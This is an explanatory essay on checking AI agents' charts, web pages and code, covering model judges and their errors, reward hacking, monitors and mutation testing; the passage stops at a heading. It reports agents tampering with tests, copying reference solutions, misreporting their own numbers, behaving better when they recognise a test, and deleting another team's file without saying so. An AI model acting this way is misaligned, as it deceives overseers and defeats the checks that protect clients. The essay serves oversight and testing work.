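In *SciDiagBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had four agents draw scientific diagrams for 110 research papers, working from each paper's text and a caption. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, judged the diagrams and ranked the agents in the same order. The last-placed agent, AutoFigure, had produced severe defects, such as overlapping text or missing characters, in 98 of its 110 diagrams. GPT-5.4 failed to identify the defects in 52 of those 98, and in 39 of the 52 it described them as strengths and gave high scores. In the other 46, it noticed the defects but deducted less than its instructions required.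 Because AutoFigure still came last, the ranking did not reveal these judging errors.

The study also compared the judges with people. Three doctoral students looked at pairs of diagrams, one by the simplest of the four agents and one from the original paper, and said which they preferred. They preferred the original in 70 of the 105 pairs that remained after the team had removed five with conflicting verdicts. Suppose an overseer had accepted each AI diagram that the judge scored above the original. Assuming no exact ties, the published agreement rates imply these results:

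| Outcome | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted, and people preferred the AI diagram | 33 | 25 |
| Accepted, but people preferred the original | 13 | 35 |
| Rejected, but people preferred the AI diagram | 2 | 10 |
| Rejected, and people preferred the original | 57 | 35 |

People thought the AI diagram was worse in 28% of the cases that Gemini 3.1 Pro would have accepted and 58% of those that GPT-5.4 would have accepted. Accepting every diagram would have raised the rate to 67%, so screening with GPT-5.4 helped only a little.

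With general criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 69.5% of the pairs. Using separate criteria for each of 11 types of diagram raised agreement to 76.2%, and adding notes on how people had applied those criteria raised it to 85.7%. Adding such notes to the general criteria made almost no difference.

Even the 85.7% figure probably overstates how well the judge would screen new work, because the judge had a human-made original beside each diagram, which is close to having an answer key, and the team had removed the pairs on which people disagreed most. The judge was also somewhat unstable. When the team scored the diagrams three times, the overall preference flipped in about 12% of cases, even with the models set to vary as little as possible.

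### Attractive diagrams with the wrong content

Wang and colleagues scored structure, content and looks separately. A score of 0.5 means the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the diagram as good as the human-made original.

| Agent | Structure | Content | Looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaperBanana | 0.533 | 0.522 | 0.554 |
| Simple two-step agent | 0.491 | 0.483 | 0.539 |
| Paper2Figure | 0.450 | 0.443 | 0.511 |
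| AutoFigure | 0.211 | 0.181 | 0.202 |

All four agents scored lowest on content, and three of them scored highest on visual appearance. The same three did better at drawing recognisable elements than at getting the facts right, and better at layout than at logic. These differences are modest, and because a model gave the scores, they may partly reflect what that model detects most easily.

Still, the simple agent's and Paper2Figure's diagrams beat the originals on looks but lost to them on content. If an overseer asks for one overall score, an attractive design can offset an arrow that points the wrong way. It is safer to ask for separate scores and set a minimum for content.

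The researchers split the criteria this finely because they expected a judge to mistake a clean layout for correct logic. They left plots out of the benchmark because plotting software is better suited to making them than an image generator is. An overseer can often check a plot's numbers directly and needs the judge only for questions such as whether the labels are easy to read.

### Judges that operate the page

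Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *WebUIProof*, tested a judge that chooses its actions one at a time. Their benchmark has 219 tasks (149 ordinary web pages and 70 interactive 3D simulations) and about 3,000 tests. Each test gives the starting conditions, the steps to take and the expected result. The judge looks at the page and its elements, chooses an action such as a click or a drag, and observes what changes, repeating this for up to 15 steps. It then checks whether the expected result occurred. Each piece of work gets an overall label of full, partial or no completion.

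Using the pages revealed faults that a screenshot wouldn't. Every 3D page by Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, built and rendered successfully, but the judge recorded full completion in only 30% of cases and no completion in 50%. Newer models would surely score higher.

The team compared the judge's labels with human labels on 100 ordinary web pages from each of three models. The labels matched on 86, 82 and 85 pages respectively. Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels, such as partial and full. The judge and the people gave opposite labels to only one, three and five pages.

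These figures are more useful to an overseer than a rank correlation because they concern single outputs. They mean that about one label in six is wrong, or at least disputed. The researchers didn't report agreement for the 3D pages, where it may be harder to tell whether dragging an object had the right effect.

In a separate test, giving the judge 15 steps instead of five raised agreement from 80% to 86.7%, and the judge stopped running out of time. But cases where it couldn't find the right element rose from 3.3% to 9%, perhaps because it got far enough to look for more elements. From such a failure alone, the overseer can't tell whether the element is missing or the judge overlooked it.

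The judge also depends on good tests. The tests that came with Tsai and colleagues' detailed specifications covered 97% of the required elements, compared with 31% for free-form requests from an earlier benchmark, which are closer to what most clients write.

The Qwen Team found a related effect with its recorded judge when it gave the planning model the checklist as well as the page, so that the planner could choose more relevant actions. The two models tested gained about 15 points on an Elo scale, a rating system from chess, although their pages stayed the same. The original plans had probably left some working features untested.

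The team also had the judge score the same recordings of 300 tasks five times. One model's rating varied by 22.5 points and the other's by 26.1, while the two models were about 40 points apart. The ratings are therefore stable enough to distinguish the models most of the time. Scores for a single page presumably vary more, because each rating averages over all 300 tasks.

### Labels a model cannot read and lines that aren't there

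A judge can also describe something it can't see. Oamen, Osei and colleagues tested this in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), using 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from scientific papers. They blurred a single label that nobody could work out from the rest of the figure, then asked eight models about it. In one chart, the hidden label was "Academic Funding". GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the chart, and expressed no doubt.

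GPT-5.2 wrote the best descriptions of the undamaged figures, scoring 91.6 out of 100, but it invented an answer for 96% of the unreadable labels. It admitted uncertainty about only 8%, so a few answers must have done both. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the figures almost as well, scoring 90.2, and admitted uncertainty in 71% of cases. None of the other models exceeded 19%. A high score for describing clear figures evidently doesn't show how a model will handle unclear ones, though the best models of late 2026 are newer and may behave differently.

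Illegible text is a fault an overseer wants to catch, but if the labels in an agent's chart are too small to read, a judge that fills in plausible words may report that they are all fine. The overseer can test for this by blurring a label in a good chart and asking the judge to read it. The judge's instructions should also allow "cannot tell" as an answer.

Oamen and colleagues also asked the models misleading questions. Some questions mentioned an item that wasn't in the figure, such as a benchmark line at 20, and asked how the results compared with it. Others gave a false value or asked for information the chart didn't contain. A model scored 1 for rejecting the mistake, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for going along with it.

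| Model | Thing that isn't there | False value | Information not in the chart | False caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

The caption score is the share of false caption claims for which the model described what the picture showed instead. The weakest model repeated almost everything the caption said.

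A checklist can easily contain the same trap. The item "the dashed target line matches the legend" assumes that the chart has a dashed target line. It would be better to ask first whether there is one, and then what it matches. Captions need similar care, because the agent that drew the figure usually wrote the caption too. The overseer can have the judge describe the figure without seeing its caption, then compare the description with the caption.

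### What human reviewers miss

People also make mistakes when judging pages. The Qwen Team noticed that human raters tended to prefer pages that looked impressive but didn't work properly. Giving the raters a checklist reduced this tendency and made them agree more often, although the team doesn't report by how much.

People also disagree. GLFuzz's raters were sometimes split, even though they only had to say whether two pictures looked identical. Wang and colleagues' raters had to decide which diagram was better, and the team removed five of 110 pairs because the raters' preferences conflicted. Removing such pairs makes sense when testing a judge, but an overseer can't remove them from real work, and they may need the most discussion.

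People are especially bad at spotting small changes. In the volume-rendering tests, nobody could see the effect of the few missing steps. People can miss even large changes when there is a short gap between seeing one picture and seeing the other, which psychologists call *change blindness*. A reviewer who flips between browser tabs has much the same problem. Having a comparator mark the regions that differ helps, because the reviewer then only has to decide whether each difference matters.

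Careful human grading also takes a lot of time. The research group Epoch AI grades models on work its own staff do regularly, including graphic design, by the standards it expects of people. Hong, Burnham and Bye write in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that this takes more work than running most standard benchmarks. The leading models in that round of grading averaged 65%, so the graders had many faults to identify. An overseer who graded every dashboard and figure this thoroughly might save little time by using agents.

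### Models that judge their own work

Having the agent, or another copy of the same model, review the work could save that time, but language models acting as judges can favour their own output, a bias researchers call *self-preference*. The work still needs a critical reviewer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on its real work tasks.

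A judge that prefers its own kind of work may notice an error and still rate the result too highly. This bias differs from the shared mistakes that weaken differential testing, because a judge that shares the agent's misunderstanding overlooks the specific error. If the judge decides whether to send a figure back for revision, either problem lets poor work through.

An overseer can use a different model as the judge, hide who made each version and vary the order in which the judge sees them. Wang and colleagues did the last two in their comparisons with human diagrams. These precautions may not remove the bias, because a model might still favour a familiar style even when its maker is hidden. Using a different company's model does not guarantee an independent judgement either, since capable models tend to make similar mistakes.

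The bias may be stronger for some models and kinds of work than for others. An overseer could measure it by mixing a few good human-made pages into the judge's queue and checking whether they score as well as they should.

### Should a program compare or a model look?

Testers disagree about how much of this work to give to models. InfoQ's *The AI Productivity Paradox in Test Automation* argues for using models that look at the screen. Most automated tests look up elements in the page's code, which can suggest that a button is usable when a viewer can see that it isn't, for example because it has blue text on a blue background or a loading symbol covers it. A test can also click a button that has appeared on the screen but isn't yet connected to the code that makes it work. The article warns that agents can now write thousands of these tests, all with the same weakness.

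*CogEvol* (2026) reports the opposite experience with models that generate slides and interactive teaching pages. Its developers found that many pages looked impressive but had buttons or other controls that did nothing. Their principle is that "interactivity must be measured, not judged". They took about 117,000 pages from real use and had a program run each one in a browser, and 21.7% had serious failures, such as crashing at the start or not responding. Such a program gives the same result each time and can identify the control that failed, and its result doesn't depend on how attractive the page looks.

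Advocates of pixel comparison can similarly argue that it always gives the same answer for the same two images, and that anyone can inspect the pixels behind that answer. It also detects changes that neither a person nor a model would see. But detecting a change doesn't show whether it matters. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, even tolerant pixel comparison flagged nearly all the harmless edits, while models trained for the task ignored most of them.

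Measuring behaviour can also produce false alarms. One of the CogEvol team's checks recognised only controls that were labelled like sliders, so it rejected valid pages that used menus or checkboxes. After fixing the check, the team restored 4,412 pages, more than half of those rejected at that stage.

The two sides differ less in practice than in their slogans, because both combine vision models with other checks. The system in the InfoQ article finds buttons through the page's code first and asks a vision model only if that fails. It then checks the server's response to confirm that the order went through, instead of relying on the model's output. Its developers also ran it alongside their existing tests for a while before letting it block a release. The CogEvol team uses a vision model for 60% of a slide's score in training and geometric rules for the other 40%.

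The main disagreement is over which verdict should count when a program and a judge conflict, and the answer seems to depend on the question. If the server has no record of an order, the payment failed, however convincing the confirmation page looks to the judge. But no program can settle whether a page is confusing, so if the order went through and the judge finds the page confusing, the overseer should look at it or show it to a few customers.

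## What happens when an agent is trained or tempted to pass the check

Software testers normally assume that faults are accidents. A programmer who mistranslates a loop or mislabels a chart isn't trying to evade a particular test. GLFuzz found so many faults in graphics compilers partly because nobody had built those compilers to get past it.

If a developer uses a check as the reward in training, the agent learns whatever behaviour passes the check, including behaviour that only appears to do the job. An agent can also find the check while working, for example in a test file in the same folder, and write code to satisfy it. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that evaluators increasingly have to consider loopholes in their tasks, because the models they assess may have had chances to learn reward hacking in training.

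The agent doesn't need to intend any of this, because repeated attempts can have the same effect. Suppose a check passes 5% of faulty dashboards, and an agent that can't build a correct one keeps submitting new versions. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one faulty dashboard has been accepted is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Training gives a model far more attempts and makes it more likely to repeat whatever passed.

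### Passing without doing the work

Besides returning a blank image, an agent can satisfy a metamorphic relation by undoing the tester's change. In the fertiliser example, shuffling the rows exposed the wrong labels. If each plant has a number in the file, an agent that knew about the shuffle could have the script sort the rows by plant number before plotting. The chart would then stay the same after every shuffle, but its labels would still be wrong.

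Differential testing fails if the agent copies the reference. Carlini's agents did this when they had their compiler call GCC for one stage. A second agent asked to make an independent chart could likewise open the first agent's file and copy it.

An agent can often satisfy a property by doing less, such as by removing the Pay button or hiding the menu on narrow screens.

Random testing also stops giving a reliable estimate of the failure rate. A thousand passes put that rate below 0.3% only if the program wasn't written to pass those particular inputs. If the generator uses the same random seed every time, a program could handle exactly those inputs and fail on all others.

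In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally define reward hacking as what happens when optimising a proxy reward (what the check measures) leads to poor performance on the true reward (what the overseer wants). A proxy is *unhackable* if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. The paper shows that leaving some terms out of the reward or ignoring small distinctions usually doesn't produce an unhackable proxy.

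### Image similarity as a training reward

Liu and colleagues built Visual-ERM, the model that lists differences between two images, partly to serve as a reward. They tested it by training small models to write code that reproduces a picture. Each small model made eight attempts at each picture, and the training favoured the attempts with higher rewards. Some runs used Visual-ERM's scores as the reward and others used DINO similarity.

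In the chart runs, the similarity reward rose quickly and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues write that this is consistent with reward hacking, and that the model was maximising the reward without improving the rendered output. The table gives average scores on separate benchmarks, where higher is better.

| Task | Starting model | Before this training | DINO reward | Visual-ERM reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
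| Charts | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.6 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Charts | VinciCoder-8B-SFT | 67.4 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Tables | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 76.8 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| Vector drawings | VinciCoder-8B-SFT | 87.9 | 86.3 | 91.6 |

For charts, these results contradict the claim. The DINO reward raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's average on the ChartMimic benchmark by 6.5 points, about three quarters of the gain from Visual-ERM. A reward can also level off without the model gaming it, for example because similarity can't exceed 1 or because the model has learned all it can from that signal.

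Much of the improvement probably came from fewer crashes. On the half of ChartMimic where the model must copy a given chart, the DINO reward raised the share of code that ran from 82.2% to 90.8%, and the score from 67.7 to 76.5. If crashed code scores zero, the average score of the charts that rendered rose only from about 82.4 to 84.3. The same calculation for Visual-ERM gives 85.9, so most of its gain on this half also came from more of the code running. Crashed code produces no image to compare, so even a crude image reward trains a model to avoid crashes.

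The evidence of harm is stronger for the other tasks. On tables, where exact text matters most, the DINO reward lowered the average by 11.5 points. On vector drawings, similarity measured by CLIP, another embedding network, rose slightly from 92.5 to 92.7, while SSIM fell from 81.1 to 76.9. The drawings still resembled the originals in general content but matched them less well in detail, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates small shifts.

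Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the tree-edit score for tables, which compares only structure and text, not the picture. The reward rose steadily during training. On two of the benchmarks, the model's tree-edit scores rose by only 0.3 points each, while a separate measure of text errors rose from 23.2 to 31.6 on one and from 26.9 to 35.3 on the other. This result fits the formal definition best, although the model improved on a third benchmark.

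So the same similarity reward helped with charts but did harm elsewhere. An overseer can't tell from a reward curve whether the reward is helping or doing harm, so they have to measure the work another way.

### Judges that favoured longer code

*The Verification Horizon* reports a similar comparison for web pages. The Qwen Team trained models with three judges. Two were static and were given only source code and fixed screenshots. The third, the interactive judge, scored a recording of the page in use.

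Under the static judges, the models learned to write more and more styling and script code, which raised the scores those judges gave them. Under the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the test scores were higher. A page with more features needs more code, but here the extra code didn't lead to better results on the test tasks. However, if the interactive judge also gave the test scores, the comparison would favour the model trained on it.

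The team attributes the difference to the fact that the interactive judge relies on what happens when the page runs. That is plausible, but this judge also receives the source code, so the recording doesn't remove the incentive to pad the code. A model might also learn which buttons the planner usually presses and make only those work.

In another experiment, the team had a model make four attempts at each page, used the interactive judge to filter them, and trained the model further on the selected pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Some of the gain may have come from the extra training itself rather than the judge's choices, because the comparison was with the same model before that training.

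### Shortcuts in software repairs

The clearest measurements come from non-visual software work. The Qwen Team trained a model to fix problems in real open-source projects, using each project's tests as the reward. Because the original developers had already fixed these problems, an agent could sometimes find their solution online or in the project's files. It could also alter the tests.

The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. This seems to have made many shortcuts ineffective. Attempts in which the agent tampered with the tests succeeded 47.29% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall. But attempts in which it retrieved part of an existing solution succeeded 72.34% of the time. These correlations don't show that the shortcuts caused the differences, since an agent may try different shortcuts on easy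 and difficult tasks.

The team then added a monitor that checked each attempt's commands, network access and file edits for suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix. Training penalised any attempt that matched one. Periodically, a reviewing agent read a sample of recent attempts to look for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

The table shows results as percentages of all attempts, averaged over three versions of the SWE-Bench test. A pass is "clean" if the monitor found nothing suspicious.

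| Training | Clean passes | Passes by shortcut | All passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the monitor | 40.22 | 28.57 | 68.79 |
| With the monitor | 60.53 | 0.56 | 61.09 |

With the monitor in training, the total pass rate fell by 7.7 points while clean passes rose by over 20. An overseer who looked only at the test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. On one of the three versions, that model passed more often by shortcut (41.35%) than cleanly (36.49%).

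The same monitor was used to train the model and measure the result, so some passes counted as clean may have relied on shortcuts that the monitor didn't recognise. The fall in total passes suggests that the model gave up at least some shortcuts without finding equally effective replacements. Checking a sample of the clean passes by hand would help to show how many were genuine.

### How often current agents cheat

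Models still cheat after training, though some do so rarely. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating when it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

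| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

At these rates, an overseer who gave each model 1,000 similar jobs would get about 8 cheated results from the best model and 628 from the worst. But the uncertainty is large, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The definition also includes careless or forbidden actions that don't fool any check, so the rates don't directly predict how often an agent would cheat to pass a test of a chart or a page.

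The measured rate of cheating depends on how cheating is defined. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses a model to search the full record of each run for cheating. Because the model may miss some cases, the institute treats its results as lower bounds.

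A low cheating rate in a test may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they concern a single task. Across a wider set of tasks, peralice found that Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although the two models tied in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters a lot.

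Instructions and other agents' behaviour also affect whether an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents were told in their instructions that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among those that could see a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated.

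The cheating also continued on new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. Anyone overseeing a team of agents should therefore keep rejected cheats out of the shared record, not just label them as rejected.

### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

An overseer can keep some relations secret. Suppose there are 20 relations and the overseer uses five at random for each delivery. An agent that tailored its code to ten of them and failed the other ten would pass with probability 252/15,504, or 1.6%. The protection weakens if the agent sees which relations it has failed. If it learns all five each time, it will have seen roughly 14 of the 20 after four deliveries.

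Secrecy also makes the feedback less useful, because an agent can't easily repair a fault it isn't told about. One compromise is to let the agent work with ten of the relations and use the other ten only for the final decision.

The overseer can easily choose the random seed after the agent has delivered its work. The agent may then know that the rows will be shuffled, but it can't prepare for the particular shuffle. The overseer should record the seed so that anyone can reproduce a failure. A fresh seed doesn't help against a script that sorts the rows back into order, because sorting undoes every shuffle. To catch such a script, the overseer needs a different relation, such as swapping the fertiliser names in the data and checking that the bars swap too.

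*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for instance by storing the expected answers or editing the test files. Hidden tests helped detect cheating only minimally, while a model acting as judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Hidden tests may have helped so little because honest mistakes fail them too. But an overseer who only wants to reject faulty work doesn't need to know whether the fault was deliberate, so hidden tests may be more useful for deciding whether to accept work than this result suggests.

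Hiding the reference program is harder. An agent that ports a program usually has to read the original, as Claude did with the Opus codec. The overseer can instead check that the delivered program doesn't depend on the reference by testing it on a computer where the reference isn't installed. Claude's C compiler would have failed such a test at the stage where it called GCC. Two agents making independent charts need separate folders and no access to each other's messages.

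### Separate authors for the work and the checks

An agent that writes its own checks can make them easy to pass. Even without cheating, it may be a poor critic of its own work. When Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct criticise and revise its own charts, its average score fell from 69.6 to 65.7. With criticism from Visual-ERM, the score rose to 77.6, a gain almost as large as that from training on Visual-ERM's scores. Visual-ERM had special training for the task that the other model lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-criticism.

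Using a second agent to write the checks takes more computing, and somebody has to spend time settling disagreements between the two agents. The second agent also has to work from the client's request rather than the finished code.

The overseer can also set traps. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes coding tasks with planted shortcuts, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. A trap for the fertiliser chart might be a file called "expected_chart" in which one bar has the wrong height. If that height appeared in the agent's chart, the overseer would know the agent had copied it from the file. Each trap catches only one kind of shortcut, and peralice's results suggest that some models may behave better when they recognise a test.

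### Reviewing how the work was done

A finished chart may look the same whether the script computed the bar heights or the agent typed them in. The record of the agent's work can show which happened. An overseer can use a program to search the record for suspicious actions, such as opening the test files, writing numbers directly into a script or calling the reference program. A model can then read the cases it flags.

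This was the most successful remedy in the Qwen Team's software experiment, but it requires complete logs and someone to keep the list of patterns up to date. It also raises false alarms, since an agent may have a good reason to open a test file. The agent's own summary can't replace the logs. peralice found that Fable 5.2 had sometimes described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, which at first made the cheating look like a mistake by the grader.

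### Correcting a judge with stored runs

An overseer who finds that a judge gives high scores to bad work can change the judge's instructions, but the change may create new errors. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a way to test such changes on past work. The researchers trained a model to build small forms, such as one for choosing a flight. A judge scored each form on four criteria, and the reward was the weighted average of the scores, or zero if the form failed to render.

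A form could earn a high reward even if its controls couldn't submit the right values. The researchers therefore had a simulated user fill in the forms and a second agent carry out the booking. A form counted as a success if the database ended up in exactly the right state. Another model, Claude Opus 5, compared these outcomes with the rewards, treating any reward of at least 0.5 as a prediction of success. It then proposed changes to the criteria and recalculated the rewards for the stored forms. Because the forms stayed the same, any change in the rewards came from the new criteria.

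This, together with earlier training on successful examples, raised the share of tasks that a small model solved in at least one of three attempts from 9.33% to 58.00%. That gain combines the effects of the revised rewards and the earlier training, so it doesn't show how much the rewards contributed. The method also depends on an objective outcome, such as a correct booking, which is known only after running the whole task. To judge something like whether a chart is honest, people would have to label the stored examples and add new ones as the agents changed.

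### Can a fixed check last?

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where the policy is the model in training. It argues that developers have to keep improving the checks as the models improve.

The Qwen Team's results fit this claim but don't prove it. Training without a monitor eventually reduced clean performance, while the pass rate stayed high. But the team compared a monitor that it kept updating with no monitor. To test whether the updates were necessary, it would also have to train a model with a fixed monitor.

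Liu and colleagues' results show that a fixed check can keep working for a while. They didn't change Visual-ERM during training, and the model they were training kept improving throughout the run. But they trained only one small model on a limited number of pictures, so a stronger model or a longer run might still have learned to exploit the errors that Visual-ERM overlooks.

Theory only partly supports the claim. The Qwen Team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But an overseer needs to check particular programs on a limited range of inputs, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Skalse and colleagues' result is more relevant, but it concerns whether a proxy can be hacked at all, and a particular model may never find a way to do it.

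Cheating does not always increase with capability, either. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. This may be due to better training or a better ability to recognise tests.

The claim seems too strong for checks that define the whole task. If a client wants a port whose output matches the original bit for bit, a more capable agent can't pass the check without doing what the client wants, as long as the inputs are fresh and the port runs without the original. The claim is more convincing for checks that are proxies, such as an image-similarity score or a judge's opinion of a page. An overseer using a proxy can have people regularly grade a small sample of accepted work. If the pass rate rises while the grades stay the same or fall, the check probably needs replacing.

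## Measuring what the checks catch and what people must still inspect

An overseer can measure a set of checks before relying on it by inserting known faults and counting how many the checks catch. Software testers call this *mutation testing*. They make many copies of a working program, put one small fault in each, and run all the checks on every copy. Each faulty copy is called a *mutant*. The checks *kill* a mutant if at least one check fails on it, and otherwise it survives.

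kqr (2026), in *Killed any mutants lately?*, gives examples of suitable faults, such as changing a plus to a minus, deleting a call to a function or replacing one constant with another. Some changes turn out to make no difference to what the program does. Testers call these *equivalent mutants* and leave them out of the score when they can identify them:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

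*Teralizer* (2025) gives a simple example. A function returns the absolute value of x, and its only test checks that the absolute value of 0 is 0. The tester changes the condition "x ≥ 0" to "x = 0", so the function returns negative results for positive numbers. The test still passes, but a property-based test that tried several inputs would catch the fault.

The more common measure, code coverage, would count the code as covered because that weak test ran it. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) describes a serious flaw in a financial protocol that could have let attackers drain funds. Mutation testing revealed the flaw, but coverage figures had not. kqr reports mutation scores below about 40% on every real program tried.

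### Seeding faults in charts and pages

A random change to an agent's code may crash it or have no visible effect. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) instead describes altering a function's output so that it breaks the property under test. An overseer can similarly edit the plotted numbers or the page in the browser without understanding the agent's code. The edit has to apply to every run, because otherwise a metamorphic test would compare a faulty picture with a good one.

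The table lists five visual faults, with a check that should catch each and one that would miss it.

| Seeded fault | Check that should catch it | Why | Check that would miss it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The labels of bars A and B are swapped | Add 10 cm to A's heights (metamorphic) | The bar marked B rises instead | Shuffling the rows |
| A banner has moved and hides the Pay button on narrow screens | The button is on top at its own centre, at every width (property) | The browser reports the banner there | Comparing page element trees |
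| A heat map's colours run from 0 to 50 °C but its colour bar says 0 to 100 °C | Looking up a cell's colour on the colour bar gives the cell's value (property) | The bar gives twice the true value | Checking that hotter cells are redder |
| A German label is cut off | No text is wider than its box, in any language (property) | The browser can measure both widths | Comparing English screenshots |
| The axis says metres but the numbers are centimetres | Compare with a second script written from the client's request (differential) | The axis titles differ | Adding 10 cm to every height |

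Small details of a seeded fault can affect whether a check catches it. In the earlier fertiliser example, shuffling the rows exposed the wrong labels because they depended on row order. Shuffling would not expose a fixed swap of A and B, however many times it was repeated.

The overseer also needs to seed harmless changes, because a check that rejects everything would catch every seeded error. *QuCheck* (2025) measured the false alarms of property-based tests for quantum programs by using equivalent mutants, which are altered programs that behave the same as the original. For a web page, the overseer might move a paragraph by one pixel or reorder two style rules that don't affect each other, and count any alarm as false.

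Ten seeded faults are too few for a reliable estimate. If the checks catch 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If they catch 80 of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%.

### Interfaces that nobody has seen in advance

Testers often have to write checks for an app before they know what its interface will look like. *The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev and Turner, 2026) describes how the software company Evil Martians did this for a benchmark governed by the Rails Foundation. In some tasks, agents build whole web apps from product-level instructions, and different runs can produce different valid buttons, forms and sequences of pages. The checks therefore operate each app from the outside, through a browser or web requests, and have to accept any valid design.

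Dementyev and Turner include UI mutation testing among their techniques. An overseer could apply this by disconnecting the Save button in a working app, which should make the checks fail. The checks should still pass if the overseer instead renames the button "Keep" or moves it to the top of the page. A check that looks for a button labelled exactly "Save" would catch the disconnected button but raise a false alarm about the renamed one.

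### Published catch rates

Published rates vary widely. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested metamorphic relations on 12 very small programs, using seeded faults that broke scientific behaviour, such as conservation of a quantity or convergence. Its version of the mutation score averaged 0.275 when the relations matched the type of fault and 0.061 when they didn't, both far below the 90% in Chen and colleagues' 2018 review. The difference between the two averages fell short of the paper's own threshold for a large effect, but it fits the pattern in the table of visual faults, where each check catches some kinds of fault and misses others.

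Only about 5% of the faults in Li and colleagues' study overlapped with those from a standard mutation tool. A good score against standard mutants may therefore be weak evidence that a check catches faults in the science.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) seeded faults in 40 projects. On average, each property-based test caught about 50 times as many faults as each unit test. But unit tests caught more in total. They caught 1,365 of the 1,610 faults that any test caught, while property-based tests caught 467, according to the study's figures as given in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026).

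Canedo's own property-based tests, for an air traffic control simulator, added much less. Of 366 mutants, they caught only three that the handwritten tests missed, while the handwritten tests caught 64 that the property-based tests missed. One reason was that some properties took their expected values from the code they were testing. For example, one fault made the oval path of a waiting aircraft 24% too narrow. The test allowed an error of only 6%, but it passed because it calculated the expected width from the same faulty speed.

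When Canedo rewrote that test to use the published flight procedure, it caught 8 more of the 46 mutants in that part of the program. When Canedo made a different, sound test depend on the code, that test no longer caught 4 of 19 mutants. These results come from one person's work on one system, but Canedo predicted each effect before measuring it. A chart test has the same dependence on the code if it calls the agent's own averaging function to work out how tall a bar should be.

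Measuring catch rates can take a lot of computing. At one second per page, running 1,000 generated pages for each of 100 seeded faults would take nearly 28 hours. Ravi and Coblenz found that 76% of the faults their property-based tests caught appeared within the first 20 inputs. Running 20 pages per fault would take 33 minutes, but would have only a 26% chance of catching the Pay button that left the screen in 1.5% of generated cases. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) proposes a measure for metamorphic relations that takes less computing. It counts the code that runs for some of a test's inputs but not others.

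### Tests that agents write

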